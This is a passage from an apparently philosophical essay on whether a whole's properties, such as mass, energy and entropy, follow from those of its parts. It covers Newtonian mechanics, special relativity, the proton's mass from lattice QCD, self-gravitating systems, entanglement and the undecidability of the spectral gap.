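McQueen concludes that the mass assigned to the whole must be the sum of the parts' masses, because multiplying that sum by the acceleration of the centre of mass gives the force exactly, and the other admissible accelerations are close to that one. He calls this a complete deductive explanation of the rule. In his doctoral thesis, *A priori entailment and the metaphysics of science*, he also treats the additivity of mass as an a priori consequence of Newton's laws, and he attributes the gaps in the physicists'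 version of the derivation to simplification.

McQueen compares the additive mass with a mass one unit larger but omits the detailed calculations, so the following test is not McQueen's. Let two particles of 1 and 3 kilograms accelerate in the same direction at 3.9 and 4.0 m/s². The total force is 3.9 + 12 = 15.9 newtons. Dividing it by the two accelerations gives 4.077 and 3.975 kilograms, so step 3 rules out every mass outside that range. A mass of 5 kilograms, one unit more than the sum, is well outside it. The range includes 4 kilograms, but also 3.98 and 4.05 kilograms, and for each of these masses some admissible acceleration gives exactly 15.9 newtons.

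Step 4 has to determine which of these masses to use. If all the accelerations between 3.9 and 4.0 count equally, the mass that minimises the squared errors is about 4.025 kilograms, not 4. This mass also makes the largest error smaller. The calculated force is never wrong by more than about 0.2 newtons, whereas with a mass of 4 kilograms it is wrong by up to 0.3. The result is almost exactly the additive mass if the acceleration of the 3-kilogram particle counts three times as much as that of the other. But those weights are the ones that define the centre of mass, and the purpose of the repair was to avoid relying on them.

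When the accelerations are close together, the procedure shows that the mass must be close to 4 kilograms, since the range narrows as the accelerations approach each other. But it can fail completely when they differ a lot. For example, if two particles circle each other with no outside force, the total force is zero and the admissible accelerations presumably include values in both directions. A mass of zero then fits all of them exactly, while any other mass fits only an acceleration of zero.

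If both particles accelerate at the same rate, the only admissible mass for the pair is exactly 4 kilograms. To extend this result to other motions, we have to assume that the pair's mass is constant, whether its parts move together or differently. The argument for the centre of mass also depended on this premise. With it, the equal-acceleration case is enough, and we don't need to consider a range of accelerations.

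Naturalness might support this premise more directly than it supports McQueen's procedure. The masses of Newtonian particles do not change with their motion, so a constant mass for the composite would resemble them more closely than one that varied with the motion of its parts. McQueen argues similarly that physicists reserve the word "mass" in relativity for a quantity that is the same in every frame of reference. But a philosopher who doubts that naturalness helps fix the meanings of words would have no reason to accept either argument. Perry rejects the appeal to naturalness as needlessly heavy metaphysics.

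### What needs explaining

Perry asks instead whether mechanics would be missing anything if composites had no masses of their own. Perry considers a rigid molecule made of a 2-gram particle and a 3-gram particle, and asks how fast it accelerates when pushed along the line between them with a force of 2 micronewtons. (Perry writes newtons, but the other units require micronewtons.)

1. The distance between the particles cannot change, so both must have the same acceleration along that line. Call it x, in millimetres per second squared.
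2. By the second law, the net force on the lighter particle is 2x micronewtons and the net force on the heavier one is 3x.
3. The two net forces add up to the outside force of 2 micronewtons, because the forces inside the molecule cancel. So 2x + 3x = 2, and x = 0.4.

A single 5-gram particle would also accelerate at 0.4 mm/s² under this force. The third step adds 2 and 3, but the molecule's mass is not among the premises. If the molecule is not rigid, calculating its motion requires more information about the forces between the particles, but no further facts about mass. The laws determine the motion of every particle, and those motions together determine the motion of the molecule.

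Perry uses this example against philosophers who treat additivity as a basic principle, independent of the laws of motion. On their view, the molecule has a mass of 5 grams because the principle assigns it that mass, but it behaves like a 5-gram particle because its parts obey Newton's laws. The two explanations have almost nothing in common, yet they give the same number for every composite. In a theory that contains both, this agreement is a coincidence, which Perry calls "unexplained choreography". The remedy is either to make additivity depend on the laws of motion or to give up the claim that composites literally have masses.

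Perry's argument gives a good reason to want a derivation of the rule but does not fully supply one. Perry concedes that, on most accounts, the laws for particles entail only that a composite behaves approximately like a particle of a certain mass, at least in ordinary conditions and when it is not spinning, and not that it literally has a mass. Perry calls this an effective mass and thinks it captures everything physically significant about the rule. Anyone who agrees can regard McQueen's remaining gap as mostly a question of what to call the result. Someone who thinks a bag of sugar has a mass in the same sense as an atom still needs a premise that connects behaving like a 1-kilogram particle with having a mass of 1 kilogram.

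The argument also assumes that bodies consist of point particles. If matter could be divided forever, there would be no smallest parts from whose masses the masses of larger bodies could be derived. A critic might then say that only a principle of additivity could rule out a whole less massive than one of its parts. Perry replies that the laws of motion may also rule this out. A given force must produce the same motion whether a physicist treats a block as one body or as many smaller ones, and masses that did not add up would give conflicting predictions. Perry does not work out this reply in detail.

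Not every additive quantity depends on the laws of motion in this way. Perry (2024), in *On Mereology and Metricality*, distinguishes merely additive quantities, such as mass and electric charge, from properly extensive ones, such as length, volume and duration. If one rod is shorter than another, the longer rod has a part as long as the shorter one. But a more massive object need not have a part with the same mass as a less massive one. A muon, an unstable particle similar to an electron, is about 200 times as massive as an electron, but on a straightforward reading of current physics it has no parts, so no part of it has the mass of an electron. This is consistent with the additivity of mass.

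Perry attributes volume primarily to regions of space and only derivatively to the things that occupy them. The fact that ethanol and water shrink when mixed is therefore not a counterexample, because the two liquids occupied different regions before they were mixed.

*Properly Extensive Quantities* (2022) argues that we need this close connection between length and parts to explain why certain ordinary length measurements are reliable, and that the connection does not come from the laws of motion. When two measuring rods of different lengths lie side by side, the longer one extends past the other, even in a world that lasts only an instant, where nothing has time to move. Resistance to acceleration, by contrast, concerns how things move when forces act on them. If the rule for combining masses depends on the laws of motion, a theory with different laws may have a different rule.

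## Why mass does not add up in special relativity

In Newtonian mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. In Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), momentum also depends on how the body's speed compares with the speed of light. In relativity, the mass of a whole is generally not the sum of the masses of its parts.

### From energy and momentum to mass

A free particle of mass m and speed v has an energy E and a momentum p, where

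E = γmc², p = γmv and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here c is the speed of light. The factor γ is 1 for a particle at rest and grows without limit as the speed approaches c. Energy and momentum both depend on the frame of reference, since an observer who travels with the particle finds it at rest. But one combination of them does not:

E² − p²c² = γ²m²c⁴(1 − v²/c²) = m²c⁴.

*The Most Famous Equation* (Lange, 2001) explains this geometrically. Energy and momentum are components of a single arrow in four-dimensional space-time, and the arrow's length gives the mass. Observers in different frames divide the arrow differently between energy and momentum, but they agree on its length.

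For several particles that do not interact, the mass of the whole follows in three steps:

1. The total energy E is the sum of the particles' energies, and the total momentum p is the vector sum of their momenta.
2. The equations that convert energy and momentum from one frame to another are linear, so they convert the totals in the same way as the values for one particle. E² − p²c² is therefore the same in every frame for the whole system too.
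3. The system's mass M satisfies the same equation as a particle's mass: M²c⁴ = E² − p²c².

Step 3 is more than a definition, because M measures the system's resistance to acceleration. In a frame where the total momentum is zero, M equals E/c². If the system drifts slowly at velocity V, its momentum is EV/c², which is MV, so a push changes its velocity by the same amount as it would change the velocity of a particle of mass M.

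For two particles with masses m₁ and m₂, the equation becomes M² = m₁² + m₂² + 2γm₁m₂, where γ now depends on their relative speed. If they move together, γ is 1 and M is m₁ + m₂. If two 1-kilogram bodies move apart at 0.6 times the speed of light, γ is 1.25 and M is √4.5, or about 2.12 kilograms. As McQueen notes, masses add only when the parts have the same velocity.

The extra mass does not depend on any force between the parts. Coffey (2021), in *On the Ontology of Particle Mass and Energy in Special Relativity*, describes eight particles of equal mass m flying outwards from a point at the same speed. Their momenta cancel, so the mass of the group is 8γm. At 0.6 times the speed of light, this is 10m, although no force acts on any of the particles.

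### Light, hot water and a nucleus

Photons, the particles of light, have no mass, and their momentum is E/c. Suppose two photons, each of energy E, travel in directions that differ by an angle θ. Their total energy is 2E and their total momentum is (2E/c)cos(θ/2), so

M²c⁴ = 4E² − 4E²cos²(θ/2) = 4E²sin²(θ/2), and M = (2E/c²)sin(θ/2).

A pair of photons, each with energy E, has no mass if they travel in parallel, a mass of E/c² if their directions differ by 60 degrees, and a mass of 2E/c² if they travel in opposite directions. Each photon has zero mass in every case, so the photons' masses alone cannot determine the mass of the pair.

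Such pairs appear when an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, and both disappear. Physicists usually give particle masses in millions of electronvolts (MeV), a unit of energy, and leave out the factor c². The electron and the positron each have a mass of 0.511 MeV. If they are almost at rest, they produce two photons of 0.511 MeV each, travelling in opposite directions. The pair of photons has a mass of 1.022 MeV, the same as the electron and positron had together, because the total energy and momentum have not changed. Caruso and Oguri (2026), in *Mass in the Light of Special Relativity*, describe the result of such a process as a system with zero mass, but that is true only of each photon.

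This casts doubt on the common statement that mass turns into energy. In one of Lange's examples, a tritium nucleus decays into a helium-3 nucleus, an electron and an antineutrino, whose masses add up to 0.0186 MeV less than the mass of the tritium nucleus. But as a group, the products still have the mass of the tritium nucleus, because their kinetic energy counts towards the group's mass. As Coffey reports, Lange concludes that the apparent conversion comes from a change in how people describe the system, from the mass of one body to the sum of several masses.

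Heating a body also increases its mass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy* gives Einstein's original result that a body at rest gains mass L/c² when it absorbs energy L. Heating a kilogram of water by 100 kelvins takes about 420,000 joules. Dividing by c² (about 9 × 10¹⁶ in metric units) gives a gain of about 5 × 10⁻¹² kilograms, or five billionths of a gram, even though the water still consists of the same molecules.

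In these cases the whole is at least as massive as its parts. The deuteron, a nucleus that consists of one proton and one neutron, is lighter. A free proton has a mass of 938.27 MeV and a free neutron 939.57 MeV, which makes 1,877.84 MeV, but the deuteron has a mass of only 1,875.61 MeV. The difference is about 2.22 MeV, or 0.12%. Particles that do not interact could never produce such a deficit, since γ is never less than 1. Caruso and Oguri therefore add a term for the interaction. In the frame where the nucleus is at rest,

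Mc² = (sum of γmc² for each particle) + U,

where U is the potential energy of the forces between the particles. The proton and neutron attract each other, so U is negative, and it outweighs their energy of motion. Pulling them apart takes 2.22 MeV. Caruso and Oguri point out that particles in a nucleus have no definite energies according to quantum mechanics, so the two terms can only stand for averages.

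### Where the additive rules come from

The derivation replaces one additive rule with two others, for energy and momentum. Caruso and Oguri call a quantity additive only if each term in the sum belongs to a single particle. They therefore count momentum as additive but not the energy of interacting particles, because the interaction energy U belongs to the pair. Often this makes little difference. When a proton with a kinetic energy of a million electronvolts approaches another, their electrical energy is only about 10 electronvolts at a distance of 10⁻¹⁰ metres. It becomes comparable to the kinetic energy only at about 10⁻¹⁵ metres. Physicists can therefore add up the energies of the individual particles before a collision and again after it, but not during it.

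The potential energy U is an approximation in relativity, because one particle's influence takes time to reach another. Physicists therefore include the field's energy and momentum in the totals, so the field has to count as one of the parts.

Part of the rule for energy follows from the rule for momentum. Suppose the sum of the momenta of colliding particles is the same before and after the collision, in every frame.

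1. Let P be the sum of the momenta along some direction, and E the sum of the energies.
2. In a frame moving at speed V in that direction, the sum of the momenta is γ(P − VE/c²), where γ depends on V.
3. The collision changes neither this quantity nor P, so it cannot change E.

This shows why the sum of the energies matters, but it assumes that collisions preserve the sum of the momenta. Physicists can derive that assumption from the fact that the laws of physics are the same everywhere in space. For particles that do not interact, however, the derivation starts from a function called the Lagrangian, which is itself a sum of one term per particle. The Newtonian derivation of additive mass similarly assumed that forces add. Both theories still need a premise about how parts combine, as Broad would have expected, but that premise applies to particles of every kind.

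Given these premises, non-additive mass can be derived, and the parts, their motions and their interactions determine it. For the deuteron, though, calculating U by subtracting the measured masses would only restate the mass deficit. To explain the deficit, we need a value of U, or of the deuteron's total mass, from a theory of the parts.

### The mass of the proton

A proton contains two up quarks and one down quark. If each up quark has a mass of 2.2 MeV and the down quark 4.7 MeV, their masses add up to 9.1 MeV, about 1% of the proton's mass. Caruso and Oguri give a rough reason for the difference. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a quark confined to a region about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across must have a momentum of around 200 MeV/c, so it has far more energy than its mass alone would give it. The gluon field, which binds the quarks, also has energy.

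For a precise value, physicists need quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons. Its equations are too hard to solve exactly for a proton, so Dürr, Fodor and colleagues (2009), in *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, solved them numerically by a method called lattice QCD:

1. They replaced continuous space and time with a grid, with quark fields at its points and gluon fields on the links between them.
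2. A computer generated many possible states of the fields, in the proportions that the theory requires.
3. From these they calculated how strongly a set of three quarks with the proton's properties at one time correlates with such a set at a later time. The correlation falls exponentially as the interval grows, and the rate of the fall gives the mass.
4. They repeated this for three grid spacings and several quark masses, and extrapolated to a continuous space-time and realistic quark masses.

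The calculation needed three inputs: the average mass of the up and down quarks, the mass of the strange quark and the strength of the force between quarks. Dürr and colleagues set these using the measured masses of three other particles, the pion, the kaon and the Xi. The result was 936 MeV, with a statistical uncertainty of 25 MeV and a systematic uncertainty of 22 MeV. The measured average for the proton and neutron is 939 MeV. *Nucleon Mass with Highly Improved Staggered Quarks* (2019) reports a more precise value of 964 MeV, with an uncertainty of 16 MeV.

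The calculation's inputs include facts about wholes, since pions, kaons and Xi baryons also contain quarks. But no step uses the proton's own mass, so by Broad's test that mass is not emergent.

Physicists do not obtain this total by adding up contributions, although they can divide it up afterwards. Hoferichter and Ruiz de Elvira (2025) estimate in *Nucleon mass* that 69 MeV, or 7%, comes from the masses of the up and down quarks, meaning that a proton or neutron would be that much lighter if those quarks had no mass. They attribute another 5% to the strange quark and 21% to the three heavier kinds, which appear in a proton only as short-lived quark-antiquark pairs. The remaining two thirds, about 630 MeV, comes from the gluon field. They are confident in the order of these contributions but not in the exact figures, partly because several lattice calculations give a smaller value for the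 up and down quarks.

The shares also depend on the method of division. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Proton Mass Decomposition from the QCD Energy Momentum Tensor*, attributed 9% of the proton's mass to the masses of the three lightest kinds of quark, 32% to other quark energy, 36% to gluon energy and 23% to a quantum effect called the trace anomaly. Bollweg, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice-QCD validation of hadron mass and trace-anomaly decomposition sum rules*, compared several such schemes for two particles, each made of a charm quark and its antiquark. The gluons' share was about 15% in two of the schemes, while in another the gluon part of the anomaly was about 35%. In every scheme the shares added up to the particle's mass, within the uncertainties. But like the partial molar volumes of ethanol and water, these shares are not values that the parts have on their own.

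### Relativistic mass

Someone might object that addition fails because we chose the wrong quantity. Some textbooks define a body's *relativistic mass* as γm, which increases with its speed, and call m its *rest mass*. Relativistic mass keeps Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity. It is also additive, which *What is mass?* presents as an advantage over rest mass. *Rest mass or inertial mass?* argues that, because rest mass isn't additive, one should not speak of the rest mass of a system, only of the sum of the rest masses of its members.

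Relativistic mass is energy divided by c², so it adds only when energy does. In the frame where a deuteron is at rest, its relativistic mass equals its rest mass, 1,875.61 MeV/c². The proton and neutron inside it are moving, so their relativistic masses add up to more than the sum of their rest masses, 1,877.84 MeV/c². The objection that relativistic mass is additive therefore fails for the deuteron unless one includes the energy of the interaction. Where relativistic mass does add, using it instead of rest mass only replaces one quantity with another, like switching from resistance to conductance.

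Lange prefers rest mass because it is the same in every frame. He holds that only such quantities describe what is really there, while the others partly reflect the observer's point of view. He calls it "mass" because "rest mass" suggests a special case of relativistic mass. The physicist Lev Okun, in *The Concept of Mass in the Einstein Year*, calls relativistic mass a "pedagogical virus". He objects that it combines relativistic equations with non-relativistic ones and conflicts with the four-dimensional symmetry of the theory. *On the Abuse and Use of Relativistic Mass* quotes similar advice from Einstein, who said it is better to use no concept of mass except rest mass.

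Relativistic mass is also an awkward measure of resistance to acceleration. *Learning and teaching Einstein's Theory of Special Relativity* (2020) points out that it leads to two more concepts, longitudinal and transverse mass, which have different values for the same particle. At 0.6 of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram resists a sideways push as if its mass were 1.25 kilograms, its relativistic mass, but resists a push along its path as if its mass were about 1.95 kilograms. The same review describes the debate as often more about words than about physics. That seems right as far as predictions go, because a body's rest mass and speed determine its relativistic mass.

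### How additivity returns

At speeds far below that of light, γ is approximately 1 + v²/2c². For a system whose total momentum is zero, the composition law then becomes

M = (sum of the masses) + (T + U)/c²,

where T is the ordinary kinetic energy of the parts. Masses therefore add, very nearly, when the parts move slowly and the forces between them are weak. In water at room temperature, molecules move at roughly 640 metres per second, and this motion adds only about two parts in a trillion to their mass. Mill's belief that a compound weighs as much as its elements is also slightly wrong. Burning hydrogen to make 18 grams of water releases about 286,000 joules, so once the water has cooled, its mass is less than that of the hydrogen and oxygen by about two parts in ten billion.

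How closely an object's mass matches the sum of its parts' masses depends on which parts one counts. The mass of an iron bar equals the sum of the masses of its separate atoms to about one part in ten billion. But by Caruso and Oguri's figures, the nucleus of the most common kind of iron atom is about 0.9% lighter than its protons and neutrons taken separately, and each proton or neutron has roughly a hundred times the combined mass of the up and down quarks that compose it.

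The argument about collisions also has a Newtonian version. If the total momentum is P in one frame, then in a frame moving at speed V it is P minus V times the sum of the masses. Caruso and Oguri show that momentum can then be conserved in every frame only if the sum of the masses stays the same, so if two bodies collide and stick together, the mass of the result must be the sum of theirs. In relativity, the sum of E/c² takes the place of the sum of the masses, and for slow particles E/c² is almost exactly m.

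For the generalised Nagel-Schaffner model, this approximation is a promising close analogue of Newton's rule. McQueen rejects another candidate, the exact result that masses add when all the parts have the same velocity, because it does not cover ordinary bodies. The approximation covers a gas or a jelly, whose parts have different velocities, and also gives the size of the error.

### Whether "mass" still means the same thing

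Feyerabend denied that such a derivation reaches Newton's rule. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) quotes his 1962 essay against Nagel. Feyerabend accepted Nagel's point that redefining temperature changes the sense of the gas law, and generalised it. He argued that the principles that give an old term its meaning usually conflict with the new theory, so scientists who accept the new theory must give up both those principles and the old meaning. His example was mass, which is an intrinsic property of a body in classical physics but, he held, a relation between a body and a frame of reference in relativity. If he is right, the reduction of Newton's mechanics to Einstein's only looks homogeneous, because the two theories use the same word for different concepts.

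The example works only for relativistic mass, since rest mass is the same in every frame. Feyerabend also argued that no empirical generalisation could link the two concepts, because it would imply that light travels infinitely fast. That is a fair objection to an exact link, but an approximate one requires only that bodies move much more slowly than light. Still, no quantity in relativity has all the features of Newton's mass:

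| Quantity | Same in every frame | Adds for parts that do not interact |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian mass | Yes | Yes |
| Rest mass | Yes | No |
| Relativistic mass | No | Yes |

The philosopher Hartry Field responded to this mismatch in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that Newtonians' word "mass" "partially" referred to both relativistic quantities and determinately to neither. On this view, the statement that masses add is true on one reading and false on the other, at least for parts that do not interact. For slow, weakly bound bodies it is very nearly true on both, so Newtonians could say many accurate things without settling which quantity they meant. A reduction that allows approximation can therefore succeed on either reading.

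McQueen sees no such indeterminacy. He thinks Newton's word always referred to rest mass, and that physicists discovered Newton had been wrong about it. Norton's argument supports the idea that a word can keep referring to the same thing despite such an error. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, a false description can still pick out a quantity if no other quantity fits better. Field's case is harder because two quantities fit well. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes judging whether a term refers by looking only at the range in which its theory is accurate. For Newton's mechanics, that range includes only low speeds, at which rest mass and relativistic mass are almost equal. The proposal therefore helps explain why "mass" worked so well for Newtonians, but it may not decide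 between McQueen and Field.

Feyerabend's objection is about replacing one theory with another. It doesn't affect the derivation of a whole's mass within relativity, where "mass" means rest mass for the proton, the neutron and the deuteron alike.

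## Gravity, entanglement and undecidable properties

In relativity, a body's mass is not the sum of the masses of its parts when the parts move relative to one another or interact. Even in Newtonian physics, a body's gravitational energy is not the sum of the gravitational energies of its parts, because every part also attracts every other part.

### The gravitational energy of a sphere

A uniform sphere of mass M and radius R has a gravitational energy of −3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant. The minus sign means that pulling the sphere apart against its own gravity takes that much energy. Physicists derive the formula by imagining that the sphere, with density ρ, grows in thin layers.

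1. When the sphere has grown to a radius r, its mass is 4πρr³/3. The next layer, of thickness dr, has a mass of 4πρr²dr.
2. Bringing a mass m from far away to the surface of a sphere of mass m′ changes the energy by −Gm′m/r. For this layer, the change is −(16π²/3)Gρ²r⁴dr.
3. Adding up the layers from the centre to the surface gives −(16π²/15)Gρ²R⁵. Since M is 4πρR³/3, this equals −3GM²/5R.

Doubling the mass at the same density multiplies M² by 4 and R by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, so it multiplies the energy by about 3.17. Two separate spheres have only twice the energy of one, and merging them would release the difference.

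The short-range forces that hold a solid together also produce energies that do not quite add, but the discrepancy is a surface effect. A cube with n atoms along each edge, in which atoms bond only to their nearest neighbours, has 3n³ − 3n² bonds. The first term is proportional to the number of atoms, and the second corrects for the atoms on the surface, which have fewer neighbours. Two cubes with ten atoms along each edge have 2,700 bonds each. Pressing them together face to face creates 100 new bonds, which increases the total by 1.9%. A cube with 100 million atoms along each edge would be a few centimetres across, and pressing two of them together would increase the total by less than two parts in a billion.

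Gravity acts between all pairs of particles, however far apart they are, so its effect on the total does not shrink in this way. *A New Thermodynamics from Nuclei to Stars III* gives the gravitational energy of N particles as proportional to N², so the energy per particle never approaches a fixed value. If the density stays the same, the growth is slower because particles are farther apart in larger bodies, but the energy per particle still increases without limit. Gravitational energy is negligible in small objects. A 1-kilogram ball of rock has about a billionth of a joule, whereas breaking the bonds between its atoms would take millions of joules. The Earth, treated as a uniform sphere, has about 37 million joules of gravitational energy per kilogram, which is comparable with the energy of its chemical bonds.

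The gravitational energy of any set of particles is easy to derive from their masses and positions, using only Newton's law. Each pair contributes −Gm₁m₂/r, and adding these contributions gives the total. One could even call the energy a sum, though each term belongs to a pair of particles and not to a single one.

### Bodies that get hotter as they lose energy

Gravity can make a system hotter as it loses energy. Consider an isolated cloud of particles, held together by its own gravity, that is neither expanding nor contracting overall. The virial theorem of Newtonian mechanics implies that the cloud's gravitational energy U is −2K, where K is the total kinetic energy of the particles. The total energy K + U is therefore −K. Suppose K is 5 units, so that U is −10 and the total is −5. If the cloud radiates 1 unit and settles down again, the total is −6, K is 6 and U is −12. Temperature is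 proportional to K, so the cloud is 20% hotter after losing energy, which means that its heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree, is negative.

The astronomer Donald Lynden-Bell recalls in *Negative Specific Heat in Astronomy, Physics and Chemistry* that experts in statistical mechanics thought he was "talking nonsense" when he first used the idea of negative specific heat. He was trying to explain a result of Vadim Antonov, who had studied a self-gravitating gas in a spherical container. Antonov found that if the gas is more than about 709 times as dense at the centre as at the wall, its equilibrium state is not a maximum of entropy, although physicists usually assume that a gas in equilibrium is in its most probable state, the one with the most entropy. Lynden-Bell and a colleague, Wood, explained that this happens because the core of such a gas loses heat to the outer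 part, contracts and becomes hotter, so it loses heat even faster.

The sceptics had a reason for their view. As *Remarks about the thermodynamics of astrophysical systems in mutual interaction* (2016) explains, a standard formula makes heat capacity proportional to the average square of a system's energy fluctuations, which cannot be negative. But the formula assumes that the system is in equilibrium with a much larger body at a fixed temperature. A system with a negative heat capacity cannot stay in equilibrium with such a body, because a small loss of heat makes the system hotter than the body, so it loses more. According to *Gravity and Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Classical Matter* (2010), physicists must therefore treat such systems as isolated, with a definite total energy. The entropy of an isolated system increases with energy at a rate of 1/T, where T is the temperature. If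 T falls as the energy rises, this rate increases, so a graph of entropy against energy curves upwards.

Large bodies with short-range forces do not stay on an upward-curving stretch of the graph of entropy against energy. They can separate into two portions, one with more energy and one with less, and because the graph curves upward, the two together have more entropy than the uniform body had. This works because the energies of the portions add up, apart from a negligible surface term. In a self-gravitating cloud they do not, so the cloud cannot leave the stretch this way. The surface term is not negligible in very small bodies, so they can have negative heat capacities even without gravity. *Dynamics and Thermodynamics of Systems with Long Range Interactions* reports that experimenters have claimed to see signs of this in fragmenting nuclei and clusters of atoms.

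Entropy is not additive either. For an ideal gas of N particles in a volume V, the entropy per particle is a constant plus k[ln(V/N) + (3/2)ln T], where k is Boltzmann's constant. If a uniform cloud doubles in mass at the same density, V/N stays the same, but by the virial theorem T increases by a factor of 2^(2/3). The entropy per particle therefore increases by k ln 2, and the total entropy more than doubles.

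Lynden-Bell points out that two bodies with negative heat capacities never reach equilibrium when they exchange heat. The hotter one loses energy and becomes hotter, while the colder one gains energy and becomes colder. A body with a negative heat capacity therefore cannot consist of independent parts whose heat capacities are also negative. Yet these results follow from Newton's laws and ordinary statistical reasoning about the particles. The same reasoning helps explain why stars are stable. If nuclear fusion in the Sun's core speeds up, the extra energy makes the core expand and cool, which slows the fusion.

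### Two particles in a singlet state

Gravitational energy depends only on what the parts are like and where they are. In quantum mechanics, that information is not always enough. An electron has a property called spin, and measuring it along any axis gives one of two results, up or down. Let ↑↓ stand for a pair whose first particle is up and whose second is down along the vertical axis. Two of the possible joint states of a pair are

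singlet = (↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2 and triplet = (↑↓ + ↓↑)/√2.

Quantum theory also assigns each particle its own state, which gives the probabilities for every measurement on that particle alone. In both joint states, each particle has a 50% chance of being up along any axis. The entropy of a state with probabilities p is the sum of −p ln p, in units where k is 1, so each particle has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69. But the pair is in a single definite state, so its entropy is zero. This could not happen with two coins, since anyone who is uncertain about one coin is at least as uncertain about the pair.

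The singlet and the triplet differ in how the results for the two particles match. To find the results along a horizontal axis, one rewrites the vertical states in terms of the horizontal ones, → and ←, using ↑ = (→ + ←)/√2 and ↓ = (→ − ←)/√2. The singlet becomes (←→ − →←)/√2 and the triplet becomes (→→ − ←←)/√2. The table adds a pair of independent spins, each of which is completely random:

| Joint state | Vertical results | Horizontal results | Entropy of each particle | Entropy of the pair |
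|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlet | Always opposite | Always opposite | ln 2 | 0 |
| Triplet | Always opposite | Always the same | ln 2 | 0 |
| Independent spins | Unrelated | Unrelated | ln 2 | 2 ln 2 |

The particles' individual states are the same in every row, and their positions can be too, so these states and positions do not determine the state of the pair. Physicists call joint states like the singlet and this triplet *entangled*.

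Entanglement also affects energy. In a hydrogen atom, the spins of the electron and the proton can form either a singlet or a triplet, and the triplet has about six millionths of an electronvolt more energy. Atoms that drop from the triplet to the singlet emit radio waves with a wavelength of 21 centimetres, which astronomers use to map hydrogen in the galaxy.

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test whether the particles have further properties of their own that quantum theory leaves out. A simple version of the argument uses three axes at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose each particle in a singlet pair has a fixed result, up or down, for each axis. Measurements along the same axis always give opposite results, so the two particles' fixed results must be opposite on every axis. With three axes and only two possible results, the first particle must have the same result for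 at least two axes. If experimenters pick two different axes at random, one for each particle, the results must therefore be opposite at least a third of the time. Quantum theory predicts a quarter, and experiments agree. The argument assumes that the result for one particle does not depend on the axis chosen for the other, and that the choices of axis are independent of the fixed results. Anyone who holds that each particle's own properties fix the results must reject at least one of these assumptions.

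### Whether entanglement is a failure of reduction

The behaviour of entangled particles nevertheless follows from quantum theory. Its general rule for composite systems allows any combination of the separate states, such as ↑↓ and ↓↑, as a joint state. The Schrödinger equation determines how the joint state changes. For example, a magnetic field that acts only on the first particle can turn its spin by 180 degrees about the vertical axis. The equation implies that this converts the singlet into the triplet, although neither particle's own state changes.

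In some cases physicists can also derive the entangled state from earlier states of the parts. Suppose the first particle starts with spin up and the second with spin down, so each has a definite state. The particles then interact in a way that gives the singlet and triplet different energies. After a certain time, the Schrödinger equation gives an entangled state in which each particle is equally likely to be found up or down.

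Philosophers disagree about what this means for reduction. In 1986 Paul Teller argued that entangled particles stand in a relation that does not depend on the properties of each particle, a view he called relational holism. He contrasted this relation with ones such as being taller than someone, which depend only on the two people's heights. Tim Maudlin went further in 1998, concluding that the state of a whole does not always reduce to the states of its parts, even together with their relations in space and time. On his view, quantum theory therefore contradicts a central idea of reductionism.

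Frederick Kronz and Justin Tiehen argued that the emergence in quantum mechanics lies in the way systems change. Andreas Hüttemann replied in 2005 by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. Explaining the state of a whole by the simultaneous states of its parts fails for entangled systems, as Maudlin holds. But explaining how the whole changes over time works in much the same way as in classical mechanics. Physicists write down the energy of each particle and each interaction, using laws that apply to particles generally, and calculate from these how the whole changes.

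These philosophers all accept the same calculations, so much of their dispute is about what reduction requires. Nagel allowed a description of how the parts are arranged as a premise, and by that standard the joint state could be part of the description. The phrase "in the singlet state" describes the whole, so one might object that it is no better than describing two resistors as "so placed as to have a resistance of 2 ohms". The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the definition of the singlet does not mention the energy of hydrogen, which follows from the joint state together with the magnetism of the electron and the proton. Broad's test leads to a similar conclusion, since the rule for joint states is not peculiar to hydrogen or any other whole.

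But the joint state is still a fact about the pair that is missing from any separate descriptions of the two particles. Teller's view makes this less surprising, because distance has the same feature. Nobody can work out the distance between two particles from what each is like in itself, and few people would see that as a problem for reduction. Maudlin argues that physicists used to think spatial relations were the only extra facts they needed, and that entanglement shows they were wrong. So entanglement refutes the claim that the parts' own states and positions fix everything about the whole, but not the claim that a theory of particles entails how the whole behaves.

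### Encoding a computation in a material

Some properties of infinitely large materials are a more direct problem for the view that reduction is derivation. One is the *spectral gap*, the energy needed to raise a material from its lowest-energy state, called the ground state, to its first excited state. A material is gapped if this energy stays above some fixed positive amount however large the sample. It is gapless if, in the limit of infinite size, the possible energies form a continuous range starting at the ground state's energy. Distant parts of a gapped material are nearly independent, whereas a gapless material can have long-range correlations, as materials do at a phase transition.

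Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can determine for every material whether it has a spectral gap. In their models, identical particles sit on a square grid. Each particle has a fixed number of basic states and interacts only with its nearest neighbours, in the same way everywhere. A few finite tables of numbers therefore describe the interactions of the whole grid, however large it is.

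The proof builds on the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that takes any program's text as input, checks whether that program would halt on its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would halt if and only if it did not halt.

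For every number n, Cubitt and colleagues constructed a material that is gapped if a certain universal computer halts on the input n, and gapless if it does not:

1. The digits of n are the digits of one of the numbers that specify the interactions. The encoded computation begins with a quantum algorithm that extracts them.
2. The interactions favour a ground state that combines all the successive steps of the computation in one superposition. No computer runs inside the material, but its ground state contains a record of the computation.
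3. A further interaction adds energy to any record in which the computer halts. For a single record, this extra energy shrinks as the computation gets longer.
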